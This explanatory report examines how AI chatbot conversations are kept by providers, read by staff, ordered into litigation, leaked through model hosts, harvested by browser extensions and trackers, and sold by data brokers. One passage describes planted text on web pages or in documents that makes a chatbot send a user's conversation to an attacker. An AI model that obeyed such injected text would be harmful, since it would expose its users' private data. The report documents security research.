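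The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with companies that used OpenAI's API without zero data retention. Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt. OpenAI appealed, and put the chats in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. Wang told a hearing that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that the court could infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

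According to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025), the two sides then negotiated a deal, which the court approved on 9 October 2025. It ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September, except for certain accounts on an agreed list. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, apart from conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

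That left a store of chats from April to September 2025. It probably begins in April because, when the order arrived, OpenAI had not finished erasing the chats users deleted that month. An American judge who deleted a chat from a personal account in June 2025 would have seen it disappear as usual, while OpenAI kept a copy. In October 2025 OpenAI still had the store and said nobody outside the company would receive it "at this time".

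The newspapers' lawyers did obtain logs, but from a different pool. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, which the company had drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). Anderson Kill's *OpenAI’s Discovery Dispute* (2025) notes that the sample left out deleted and temporary chats, so users who had already deleted a conversation kept it out of this disclosure. OpenAI removed identifying details first, and a protective order limits what the lawyers can do with the logs. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

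The January 2025 hearing concerned "many, many billions" of stored conversations. If 10 billion of them were eligible, the sample included one in 500, and a user with 1,000 conversations from those two years would have about two in it on average. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the release of 88 million more conversations, from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. OpenAI has to remove identifying details from these as well.

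In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the newspapers allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of chats, continued deleting them after the order, and redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they were "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If the allegations are true, some of the chats covered by the order no longer exist, which would weaken the newspapers' case but help protect the privacy of the people who wrote them.

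### Who in the company reads the logs

OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a consumer's chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It records each access. Anthropic has stricter rules for chats it keeps from business users of its most capable models. By default, nobody at the company can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled process, for instance when a safety filter flags something, and they cannot alter the record of what they opened.

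Other companies allow wider access. Microsoft lets outside research organisations examine Copilot conversations, for example to study how people look for extremist material. Meta has used both people and software to review chats since at least 2023, according to its *Privacy Matters* (2023). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft warn users not to type confidential information that they would not want the company to use. OpenAI and Google also warn against typing confidential information that users would not want a reviewer to see.

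The best evidence of how closely staff can read chats comes from the companies' own investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against dissidents abroad and other critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The report describes something like an office worker having a memo polished, although NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, compared the account to a diary.

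The chats recorded one campaign from start to finish. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, in posts that hardly anyone had looked at.

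Other reports described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and a fake obituary for a dissident who was still alive. The obituary matched a rumour that Voice of America had covered in 2023. The user also said that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. OpenAI matched some of these claims to online activity but could not prove or disprove all of them. It banned the account and published its findings without naming the user.

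Investigators also look at metadata. In another case in the same report, several accounts drafted emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably based in mainland China because they wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used there and mostly worked mainland office hours. In a third case, some workers at a scam operation in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

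Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* summarises similar findings that Anthropic published in September 2026. A consultant to Mali's security authorities had used Claude to build a system that compiles files on people from mobile phone data. A religious affairs intelligence office in China had replaced many teams of analysts with one office and an AI assistant that produced thousands of investigations a month. Another Chinese bureau had written its own manual on using AI for surveillance. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Malian authorities moved their system to other models that they run themselves.

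Provider staff can read months of an official's chats, compare them with outside events, work out roughly who employs the writer, and publish what they find. The user in OpenAI's case was presumably trained in secrecy but still typed the details of a covert operation into a foreign company's service. Leaving out the user's name may not have protected them much, because colleagues who knew who wrote those status reports could probably identify the author from what OpenAI published.

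But these people attracted attention because they were breaking the companies' rules. A judge who asks about sleeping pills gives a threat investigator no reason to open her account. The two reports also cover only the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic found and chose to publish, so they cannot show how often staff read ordinary users' chats.

The cases in Mali and China also don't show an outside adversary reading anyone's chats. Security services fed a chatbot phone data in Mali and social media posts in China, all of which they had collected elsewhere. They could use a judge's chat log too, but they would first have to obtain it.

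## How have AI conversations leaked or been stolen?

A thief might be able to get the judge's 6,000 messages without breaking into OpenAI. With her password, the thief could open all of her saved chats. Some of her text may also be in the database of another app she uses, with the company that hosts that app's AI model, or on a public web page she created by pressing a share button. The table groups the main cases by where the text was exposed. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

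| Where | Date | Scale | What got out | Tied to names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider: ChatGPT bug | March 2023 | Payment details of about 1.2% of Plus subscribers; number of chat titles unknown | Chat titles, some opening messages, payment details | Payment details only |
| Provider's supplier: Mixpanel | November 2025 | — | Account details of OpenAI's API customers; no chats | Yes |
| App: Chat and Ask AI | Early 2026 | About 300 million messages | Whole conversations | — |
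| Model host: Together AI | Prompts from June and July 2026; disclosed in November | Samples, mostly from four days | Prompts | — |
| Model hosts: three that Dragos has not named | From mid-July 2026 | A couple of hundred test prompts in the largest theft; real customers' prompts unknown | Prompts | — |
| Model host: Fireworks AI | Reported in November 2026 | "Some" Notion AI chats | Chats and customer data | — |
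| Model host: NEAR AI | November 2026 | About 100 users and 18 AI agents | Account details; agents' chat histories | Account details, yes |
| User: shared ChatGPT links | Summer 2025 | Thousands | Whole conversations | Only if the text contained a name |

### Providers

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in an open-source library had begun to show some people the titles of other users' chats. If two people were active at about the same time, one might also have seen the first message of the other's new conversation. For about 1.2% of the paying Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, the bug could also expose a name, email address, billing address and the last four digits of a card. ChatGPT writes its titles from the content of the chat, so "Custody hearing preparation" could have appeared in a stranger's sidebar, though without the user's name. Nobody could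 choose whose titles they saw, so nobody could use the bug to target a particular judge.

In November 2025, an attacker breached Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to measure how customers used its API website, and copied customers' names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details. The attacker got no conversations, but a list of confirmed OpenAI customers helps someone write a convincing fake email from OpenAI. An official who typed her password into a page linked from that email would also give the attacker access to her chats. The list could have included a ministry's software developers, but probably not a judge who only used ChatGPT.

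Security researchers have also repeatedly found flaws that let malicious text on a web page or in a document cause a chatbot to send an attacker parts of a user's conversations. Providers usually fix these flaws before the researchers publish, but new ones appear as chatbots gain access to email, files and the web.

### Apps that keep their own copy

Chat and Ask AI is a phone app that passes its users' messages to models from larger companies. In early 2026 a security researcher found that a badly configured database let outsiders read about 300 million messages from some 25 million people. The database held whole conversations, some about suicide. The app kept its own copy of the messages, regardless of what the model companies did with theirs. We can't tell from the researcher's discovery whether a criminal had found the database first.

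Notion is an app for notes and shared documents, with an AI assistant that answers questions about them. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that an incident at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts AI models, had exposed customer data and some of the assistant's chats. Most Notion users had probably never heard of Fireworks. It was the second security incident the company had disclosed. People paste meeting notes and unfinished drafts into Notion, so the chats could contain much of an office's work.

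### Two million planted secrets

The best evidence about model hosts comes from Dragos, an industrial security company. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services and waited to see whether anyone read them. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

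Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets whose use shows that someone read the text around them. The most telling ones were keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts in which Dragos recorded everything that happened. Other tokens were web links, passwords and the addresses of private code stores. The method had four steps:

1. Dragos created a secret and put it in a single prompt.
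2. It sent the prompt to a chosen model by a chosen route, and noted which privacy setting it had used.
3. It watched the accounts, links and servers that the secrets opened.
4. When somebody used a secret, it looked up which prompt the secret came from.

Some of the prompts went through OpenRouter, which passes each request from an app to a host that runs the right model. Rašić (2026) reports in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* that a developer can use one connection to switch among more than 600 models at more than 80 hosts. The text is encrypted in transit, but every company along the route has to decrypt it to know where to send it next. Dragos also planted image links in its prompts so that each system that opened one revealed its address. Of the roughly 2,000 paths that Dragos mapped, several hundred ran through at least one unknown system, according to KBY Technologies'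 *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

### Three hosts that didn't know

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. All three hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside Dragos's bait prompts, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

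The largest theft took place in late October. Dragos sent one host a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in its own request, during a few short windows, and the attackers took every one. Some of the keys were in requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers from the pattern of stolen keys that the attackers were copying requests as they reached the host, but it has not confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, KBY Technologies points out, no retention setting could have protected the requests, because they were copied before the host applied one.

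In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An intruder can copy a request while the host is processing it, without needing a stored copy.

The attackers seem to have wanted cloud computing accounts. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for more credentials, and tried to switch on AI models and add users of their own. They made tens of thousands of requests to Amazon with the stolen keys. One attacker had probably got into two of the hosts at once, since someone used keys sent to one together with keys sent to the other, from a single rented server. Nothing they did suggests an interest in the content of the prompts, but they presumably took the text around the keys as well, and could search it later or sell it.

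### Cheap sellers and a Chinese laboratory

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Dragos found an open marketplace where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, had switched on logging and were collecting whatever customers sent. One, in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to a test server that Dragos had set up. A router had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace, and its operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

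VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes a test in which 17 free routers used AWS keys that researchers had planted. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes an experiment in which researchers set up deliberately weak relay services, and outsiders soon built them into working routes. The relays carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and those sessions leaked 99 credentials.

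Dragos also reported that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds among prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection. Prompts sent to American hosts that run the lab's models triggered the same system, so customers who chose an American host to keep their data out of China may have sent it there anyway. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026), citing an update from OpenRouter, identifies the lab as MiniMax and says the requests passed through AtlasCloud, Novita and StreamLake.

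MiniMax attributed the activity to its security monitoring system on 24 November, according to the Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). MiniMax said the system extracts links from some of the requests that other companies forward to it, stores them in a security log and automatically opens some of them. The system had done this to zero-retention requests too. MiniMax said it had switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached anyone else.

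That explains the opened links, but one episode involved people as well as software. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it was reading from a stored record. KBY Technologies takes this to mean a copy of the full prompt, but a list of saved links would have been enough, and MiniMax admits to keeping one. Either way, staff could look up part of a customer's prompt more than three weeks later. Atlas Cloud advised anyone who had used the MiniMax models it resells to treat the confidential information they had sent as already leaked.

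### What OpenRouter did

Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's connection for one model). Some of these measures applied to hosts the researchers had flagged, and others were precautionary. OpenRouter notified customers who might have been affected, began adapting the canary method for regular checks, and said that endpoints would have to pass validation to regain the status. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

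OpenRouter did not say which three hosts it removed, and Dragos has not named the three it found compromised, so the two groups may not be the same.

Rašić, a software developer, argues that there was no security breach and that the system worked as designed, except that some hosts broke their promises. He calls the zero-retention flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". His argument fits the sellers who logged their customers' prompts and the lab that opened the links, but not the three hosts from which intruders stole data.

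A judge is unlikely to use OpenRouter directly, but an app she relies on to summarise filings or transcribe hearings might use it, and she would see no sign of it on her screen.

### Two hosts that described their own leaks

Together AI, another model host, disclosed a leak on 21 November. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had saved samples of prompts customers had sent to three models, mostly from four days in June and July, in a private online store for use in software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that store in a public code repository. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider used the credential to download the samples and tested the secrets found in them.

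The samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Dragos dates its earliest breach to mid-July, and the last of Together's four main sampling days was 14 July, so Together may be one of the three unnamed hosts. Either way, the leak came from a copy that engineers had made for a side purpose, and a customer who read the company's general retention rules would have had little reason to expect such a copy.

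NEAR AI sells what it calls confidential inference, in which the model runs inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot look into. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder in November used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, to run code inside the sealed area of one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

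The intruder also downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users from a discontinued chat product, along with some users' account balances. They took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the sealed hardware. NEAR AI found no indication that the intruder had reached stored conversations or uploaded files in the chat product. The company published its report one day after the live requests were exposed, and its investigation may since have found more.

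### What a planted secret can and cannot detect

The use of a canary key is strong evidence because the key existed in only one prompt, no ordinary system had a reason to try it, and Dragos could identify which host had received it and under which privacy setting. An opened link is weaker evidence because a security scanner can open links without anyone reading the prompt. Dragos recorded even some large American providers fetching a link again after the request was over. MiniMax's explanation is plausible partly because such scanners are common.

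The method's main weakness is that it can't detect a thief who only reads the prompts. Suppose Dragos had spread its two million prompts evenly over 80 hosts, or 25,000 each, and a thief at one of them copied one request in 10,000 at random. On average the thief would have copied 2.5 of Dragos's prompts, with about a 92% chance of copying at least one. Dragos would very probably have found out if the thief tried the keys, but would have seen nothing if the thief wanted a minister's draft speech and ignored them, however many prompts it sent. An intelligence service collecting conversations would also ignore the keys. So "at least three" is a minimum, and a host's passing the test means only that nobody used the bait.

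The experiment also can't show how much real customers lost. Thieves stole a couple of hundred keys in October, about one for every 10,000 prompts Dragos sent. But Dragos chose when and where to send the prompts, so that rate can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary traffic that thieves took. The method also tests only what happens to new requests on their way to a model, not the security of the saved history in a ChatGPT or Claude account, where an official's three years of conversations would be.

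### Shared links and stolen passwords

ChatGPT's share button turns a conversation into a web page that anyone with the link can open. In 2025 the button came with an option to let search engines find the page, and many people seem to have ticked it without realising what it did. That summer reporters found thousands of these conversations through Google. OpenAI withdrew the option and asked search engines to drop the pages, but it could not remove copies people had already made. By August, search engines had also indexed more than 370,000 shared chats from Grok.

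The shared pages didn't show the name on the account, but many users had typed their own names, employers or medical histories into the chats. A judge who wanted her clerk to see a useful answer might well press the share button instead of copying the text into an email.

A stolen password exposes more than a shared link because it gives access to every saved chat and the account holder's name. Criminals collect passwords in bulk with malicious software that copies whatever a browser has saved, and people often use the same password on several sites. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes logins for companies' AI services as a target for this kind of theft. It also reports claims by criminals on underground forums that attacks on other targets may also capture AI prompts. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate there, so the claims are weak evidence that anyone is reading the prompts.

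Attackers can also use a chatbot to get into the accounts connected to it. Sophos cites the attack on Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. The attackers stole the digital tokens that linked Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts and used them to get into the customer records there. An official who connects a mailbox to a chatbot creates a similar link.

People can also get hold of chats without using a criminal market. Some browser extensions copy chats from the screen, and their operators sell them. If a judge is in a custody dispute of her own, the person with the strongest motive to read her chats may already know her phone's passcode.

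### Have the main chat stores been breached?

None of these cases involved an outsider copying the main store of saved chats at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The closest was the 2023 bug, which showed titles and a few opening messages to strangers. Nearly all the other chats were exposed through hosts that the user never saw, a small company's open database, a supplier's systems, or the user's own share button.

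The large providers may be better defended, since they can afford bigger security teams than the makers of phone apps. But outsiders can also find an open database or an indexed web page more easily than a theft from a provider's main store, which would become public only if the company noticed it and said so. The three hosts in the Dragos experiment had not noticed theirs.

The known thieves mostly wanted keys and passwords they could use immediately, and none is known to have targeted a particular official. That is only mildly reassuring, because a foreign intelligence service that stole a judge's chats would try to avoid notice and would have no reason to steal or use an AWS key.

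## Do data brokers trade in AI conversations, and have brokers exposed officials before?

A foreign intelligence service does not need to steal a judge's chats if it can buy them. Data brokers collect and sell personal data, usually without dealing with the people it describes. They have traded in home addresses, browsing histories and phone locations for years, and some companies now also sell what people type to chatbots. Their customers seem to be mostly marketers, but a seller who accepts any paying customer may not notice when the buyer is an intelligence service.

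### Extensions that copied whole chats

In December 2025 Koi, a security company, reported that a publisher of browser extensions (small programs that add features to a web browser) had been copying its users' AI conversations. The largest extension was Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool that hides a user's internet address from websites. The publisher also offered a second VPN, an ad blocker and a security tool. Together, the four extensions had just over eight million users in the Chrome and Edge stores.

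The copying worked like this:

1. On 9 July 2025 the publisher released an update that added it. Chrome and Edge install updates automatically, so people who already had the extension did not have to agree to anything.
2. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok or Meta AI, the extension added its own code to the page.
3. That code read every prompt and every answer, along with the time and an identifier for the conversation.
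4. The extension sent the copies to Urban VPN's servers.

Users could not turn off the copying, and it continued when the VPN was disconnected. Because it took place in the user's own browser, the chat provider's promises about storage did not protect against it. If a judge had used a temporary chat, or deleted a conversation an hour later, the conversation would probably still have been copied.

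The firm behind Urban VPN is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker that was already selling browsing histories linked to individual devices. The firm said in its privacy policy that it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes", and declared on its Chrome store page that it did not sell user data to third parties outside approved uses. Koi's examination of the code is good evidence that the extensions copied chats and transmitted them. Koi relies on the privacy policy for its claim that the chats were sold, and names no buyer. Koi has a commercial interest because it sells software that detects risky extensions, but the policy is the firm's own account of what it did.

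Eight million is an upper limit on the number of people affected, because some will have installed an extension in both browsers and others will never have opened a chatbot. Officials may be more exposed than that suggests, because people who worry about privacy are more likely to install a VPN. Google had also given Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge, which it reserves for extensions its staff have reviewed, so a careful user had some reason to trust it.

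### A searchable database of prompts

SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, which summarises a report in The Register, explains that free browser add-ons can copy AI conversations, which end up in a searchable database that customers pay to query. In March 2026 the researcher Lee Dryburgh described what customers can see, based on his searches of a platform used for "generative engine optimisation", the business of getting a brand mentioned in chatbots' answers. In 205 searches across 20 sensitive subjects, he found about 490 different prompts, word for word, from at least 435 people.

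The prompts included names, birth dates, medical details and immigration status. Dryburgh was most alarmed that healthcare workers had pasted in real patients' information. Similarly, if a court clerk with one of these extensions pasted a witness statement into a chatbot, the witness's details could go on sale without the judge or the witness knowing.

Dryburgh's results show that an outsider with access to a marketing tool could read private messages in full. They averaged little more than one prompt per person, too few for a profile. Because he searched for sensitive subjects on purpose, his results can't show what share of the database is sensitive or how large the database is.

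### Why a coded user ID does not hide the writer

The platform listed people under pseudonymous IDs instead of names. Companies often make such an ID by hashing an email address, which means running it through a formula that turns it into a fixed string of characters. Nobody can run the formula backwards to get the address, but the same address always produces the same string. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Conversations* that this lets companies recognise one person across different websites.

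Suppose the imaginary judge appears in a database as user 7f3a, with 40 prompts. There are three ways to find out who she is:

- **The text names her.** She asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter and left her signature at the bottom. Hashing her email address did nothing to the letter.
- **One prompt identifies the others.** The other 39 prompts have the same ID, so whoever reads the letter also knows who asked about the sleeping pills.
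- **A buyer tests a guess.** If the ID is a plain hash of her email address, anyone who knows the address can hash it and look for a match. A laptop could do this for every judge in the country in well under a second.

Replacing the hash with a random number would prevent only the last of these. The companies could protect her better by removing names from the text and giving every prompt a new ID, but that would make the data less useful to marketers who want to follow a customer's interests over time. Even then, the details of a case might identify her, as details in Anthropic's interviews identified some of the scientists.

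### What marketers buy

Marketers want chat data because people increasingly ask chatbots what to buy, and brands can't see those conversations on their own websites. Profound, a New York company founded in 2024, has said that it collected tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations from real users, according to MediaPost's *Measuring AI's Invisible Influence As Traditional Attribution Models Shatter*. It uses them to estimate how often people discuss a keyword or topic with chatbots, and offers these estimates to marketers on its product page, *Discover what millions of people ask AI*. Digiday covered the service's launch in *Marketers have a new audience to worry about*.

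A count of how many people asked about running shoes harms none of them, but someone has to hold their conversations to produce it. A company that holds them can be hacked or sold, or can decide to offer a more detailed product. The platform Dryburgh searched sold the text of the conversations.

Demand for AI conversations is likely to grow. In EMARKETER's *Why LLM conversations are the next big source of consumer intent data*, an executive at the advertising company Verve argues that conversations are better than searches at revealing what people intend to buy, and that marketers should start collecting them now.

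### Trackers on chatbot pages

Chat text also reaches advertising companies through trackers, code from other companies that a website includes to measure its visitors or target adverts. In spring 2026 Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what left the browser. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company, most often the conversation's web address or identifier. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what a visitor saw.

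A larger test followed in May. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 services, including 17 built for education, health or legal questions. Twenty-one of the 42 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words.

The leak of titles appears to be a side effect of how chatbot websites work. On a news site, a tracker that sends the title of each page sends a headline. A chatbot gives each conversation its own page and writes the title from the prompt, so the same tracker sends a summary of what the user asked. Some services leaked more than the summary, including a health chatbot that passed on, word for word, a prompt the judge might type, about feeling anxious and sleeping badly.

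A title alone doesn't identify anyone, so Bekos and colleagues also checked who received the email address on the account. The table gives their results for six services that judges, officials or researchers might use.

| Service | What trackers received | Who received it | Could one company link the chat to the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Titles | Meta | No; the email went to Google |
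| Grok | Titles | Google | No; no tracker received the email |
| DeepSeek | Titles | ByteDance | Yes |
| AI Lawyer (legal questions) | Titles | Meta, ByteDance | Yes; both arrived in one message |
| SciSpace (research papers) | Titles and prompts | Google, Amplitude, Intercom | Yes |
| Elicit (research papers) | Titles | Google | Possibly; they arrived separately |

ChatGPT and Grok had removed these trackers by the time the researchers ran a follow-up test. The specialised tools look worse, because seven of the eight that leaked conversations gave one company both the conversation and the user's email address. A researcher who avoids ChatGPT because of its reputation and uses SciSpace instead may be revealing the subject of an unpublished paper to three more companies.

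The measurements are limited because Bekos and colleagues ran only one session per set-up, from the eastern United States, and accepted all cookies. They recorded what the companies received, not whether anyone there read or sold it. Some recipients are ordinary suppliers. Claude, for instance, sent users' names and email addresses to Intercom, which runs its customer support window, and Anthropic names such suppliers in its policy. Google and Meta make their money from targeted adverts, so they have little reason to sell the underlying data.

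A third team, at the Spanish institute IMDEA Networks, looked at both websites and phone apps. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that several of nine leading services passed titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with an identifier that stays with the user. Some also created public links to conversations, so a tracker that received a link could have read the whole exchange. In *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, Rijo (2026) reports that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after a user rejected cookies, and that Spain's data protection regulator asked for a review at EU level.

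Private modes did much better. Jazlan and colleagues tested them in the seven chatbots that offered one and found no prompt, title, name or email address going to any outside company.

### A chatbot company that put its users' chats up for sale

A provider can also sell its logs directly. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including the chats, up for auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the plan covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and any risk score the company had given that person. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

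The attorneys general of 42 states and territories objected to Character.AI's proposed sale of user chats. Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money, but the buyer would not have to follow its privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. The contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. The judge then made the company name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

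Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Bradbury reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (2026) that the buyer will get adults' chats if the court approves the sale, while Character.ai says it has excluded the accounts of under-18s. As of 3 December, the court had not decided and users could still delete their accounts.

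The price is about $1.70 per adult American account, and it includes the brand, the apps and the AI models, so the chats sold for less than that. Few judges are likely to be among the users, but some of the young adults who told a "therapist" about their worst year will be judges and ministers in 2050, and Character.AI's promises to them will not bind whoever owns the records by then.

### When other brokered data exposed people in office

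Brokers have sold other kinds of data for much longer, and that trade has already harmed people in positions of authority. The closest precedent for chat logs is the case of Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, who was general secretary of the US bishops' conference, its senior administrative post. In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained commercial records of signals from phone apps. The records did not include names, but one phone kept appearing at Burrill's office, his official residence and meetings he attended. The same phone had used Grindr, a gay dating app, almost daily for parts of three years. Burrill resigned. The Washington Post later reported that a Catholic group in Denver had spent millions of dollars on app data to find priests who used such apps.

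The accusation in this case rested entirely on purchased data. The buyers started with nameless records, used what they already knew about one man to identify his phone, and then read the rest of that phone's records. The same method could identify someone listed only as "User 7f3a" in a database of prompts. The case also shows that a private group with a grievance can afford the data.

Two other investigations tested how easily a buyer could do this to government staff. In November 2023, researchers at Duke University reported that brokers had sold them the names and home addresses of US military personnel, along with details about their health, finances and religion, for as little as 12 cents a person. They made some of the purchases through a web domain ending in .asia. In November 2025, a group of European newsrooms that included Le Monde and Netzpolitik.org reported on 278 million location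 records from phones in Belgium, which a broker had provided as a free sample. They followed phones from European Union and NATO buildings to private homes and identified some of the owners. No one is known to have come to harm in either case, but a hostile intelligence service could have bought the same records.

Two attacks at officials' homes are better known, though brokers' role in them is less clear. In July 2020 a lawyer who had argued a case before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, came to her door dressed as a delivery driver. He killed her son Daniel, who was 20, and wounded her husband. He had compiled a file on the family that included their address and church. Salas has blamed the easy availability of such information online, but the public record doesn't establish which details, if any, he got from a broker.

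In June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state representative, and her husband, and wounded the state senator John Hoffman and his wife. In an affidavit, the FBI said that notebooks belonging to the man charged listed 11 people-search sites, which are brokers that sell addresses to the public. That suggests he used brokers or planned to. He might not have needed them, because according to news reports at the time, Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's was on a legislative page.

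These two attacks are a poor guide to the danger of chat logs, because an attacker who wants an address can get it more easily and reliably from a people-search site than from years of someone's chats. Chat logs can reveal secrets that public records don't contain, like the one whose exposure led Burrill to resign.

### Does the law reach chat logs?

Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant American rules with addresses, locations and health records in mind.

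| Law | Whom it protects | What it restricts | Would it cover a chat log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's Law (New Jersey, 2020) | Judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families | Publishing a home address or unlisted phone number after the person objects | Only an address or number inside it |
| Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act (federal, 2022) | Federal judges and their families | Brokers' trade in addresses, personal phone numbers, private email addresses and similar details | Only those details |
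| Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (federal, 2024) | People in the US | Brokers' sales of sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Probably, since it lists private messages |
| Justice Department rule on bulk data (in force since April 2025) | People in the US | Sales of sensitive data to six "countries of concern", or to buyers they control | In part, such as health or financial details |
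| Delete Act (California, 2023) | California residents | Brokers must delete a person's data on request | Yes, if the broker can match it to the person |

Both laws named after Salas's son would have made her house harder to find, but they wouldn't stop a broker from selling a prompt in which she described an illness, and they don't protect academics.

The Justice Department's rule comes closest to addressing the threat from foreign intelligence. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. For most buyers it applies only above a threshold, such as health data on more than 10,000 people. No threshold applies when a seller markets the data as being about current or recent federal employees, but a seller wouldn't market a set of prompts about running shoes that way just because it included a few hundred civil servants. The rule also exempts personal communications, and it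 is unclear whether chatbot conversations count. A foreign intelligence service could also buy through a front company in a country that isn't on the list. The rule requires American sellers to forbid such resale in their contracts, but a front company could ignore the ban.

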